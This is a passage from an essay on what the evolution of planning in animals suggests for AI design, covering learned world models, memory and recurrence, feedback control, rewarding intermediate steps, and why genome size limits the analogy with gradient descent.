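Some people conclude from evolution that an AI system should have a dynamics model from the start. Prediction probably came before planning in animals, and the planners with learned models did well in new mazes. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) argues that AI designers could learn from the sequence of control systems in evolution. *Why AI systems don’t learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an architecture in which one system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and internal control signals determine when to switch between them.

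However, the predictor and controller evolved together rather than being joined once each was finished, and each probably had other uses before planning. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, warns that robust goal-directed behaviour won't emerge just from combining modules for perception, planning and action. It compares this approach to early attempts to build computer vision from separate tricks, such as edge detectors. The Sokoban networks also developed a composable rule without a separate component for it. Animal evolution shows that one order of development worked, but not that every planner has to follow it.

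The argument for memory and recurrence is stronger, since an agent can't improve a decision by thinking longer unless it keeps the results of its earlier thinking. The example of animals adds little to this argument, because their brains are recurrent whether or not they plan. Animals also need recurrence for other reasons, such as producing the rhythm of walking. Neurons are slow and take a lot of energy to maintain, so it makes sense for a brain to reuse the same cells. A computer can instead add layers or write its intermediate results as text.

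Pursuing a goal doesn't always require memory, either. Tomasello (2025) argues in *Agency and Intentionality* that because evolution can't prepare organisms for everything they may meet, some evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals and check the results. A thermostat is a simple example. It compares the current temperature with the target and switches the heating on or off. A stateless function can do this because the room's temperature already reflects the effects of earlier actions. Feedback from the world is therefore enough for simple goal-seeking, but an agent that compares actions it hasn't taken needs somewhere to hold the comparison.

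### Rewarding intermediate steps or relying on scale

If evolution needed every intermediate step to be useful, AI designers might benefit from rewarding such steps during training. Mixing easy and hard route-finding problems worked, which supports this idea. But the easy problems in that experiment were shorter versions of the final task, whereas freezing or tracking hidden prey helps an animal in ways that have little to do with planning. A designer also has to know which steps to reward. Dennett points out that evolution discovers its means and ends together, while a designer starts with a task in mind.

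We reconstruct the history of planning from the few lineages that evolved it. Many others met some of the same conditions and never began to plan, so this history doesn't give a sequence of steps that reliably produces planning. Training on a wide range of tasks that reward prediction, memory and restraint may imitate evolution better than training on a fixed sequence of tasks.

The final inference is that planning needs no special design, because evolution had no designer. Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, argues that an explanation of intelligence must not assume intelligence, and that natural selection is a model for such an explanation. Since animals that plan exist, a process without foresight can produce planning. If birds and mammals evolved planning separately, it probably didn't depend on one unlikely event. This supports Kokotajlo's expectation that training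 can find planning without anyone designing it.

But besides enlarging brains, evolution changed their wiring, the ways they learn and the bodies they control. It also worked through a small genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, with four possibilities for each, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections, so storing even one bit for each would take about 16,000 times that capacity.

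A genome therefore can't specify each connection individually. It can influence how a brain grows and learns, but experience has to shape many of the connections. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts each weight directly to improve the output, so it can store thousands of particular responses in the weights if that improves the score. A genome has much less room for such responses, so natural selection is more likely to favour compact rules that let an animal learn for itself.

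In this respect, evolution is more like the search for good architectures and training methods than like a single training run. A training run is more like an animal's learning during its life. Human engineers have done most of that search for today's networks. So although evolution shows that planning can arise from a process that does not plan, it gives little support to the idea that enlarging one stateless design will be enough.

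The comparison isn't exact, because gradient descent can also produce a system that keeps learning after training. A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A stateless network that receives only the current situation can't learn from its earlier attempts even in this way.
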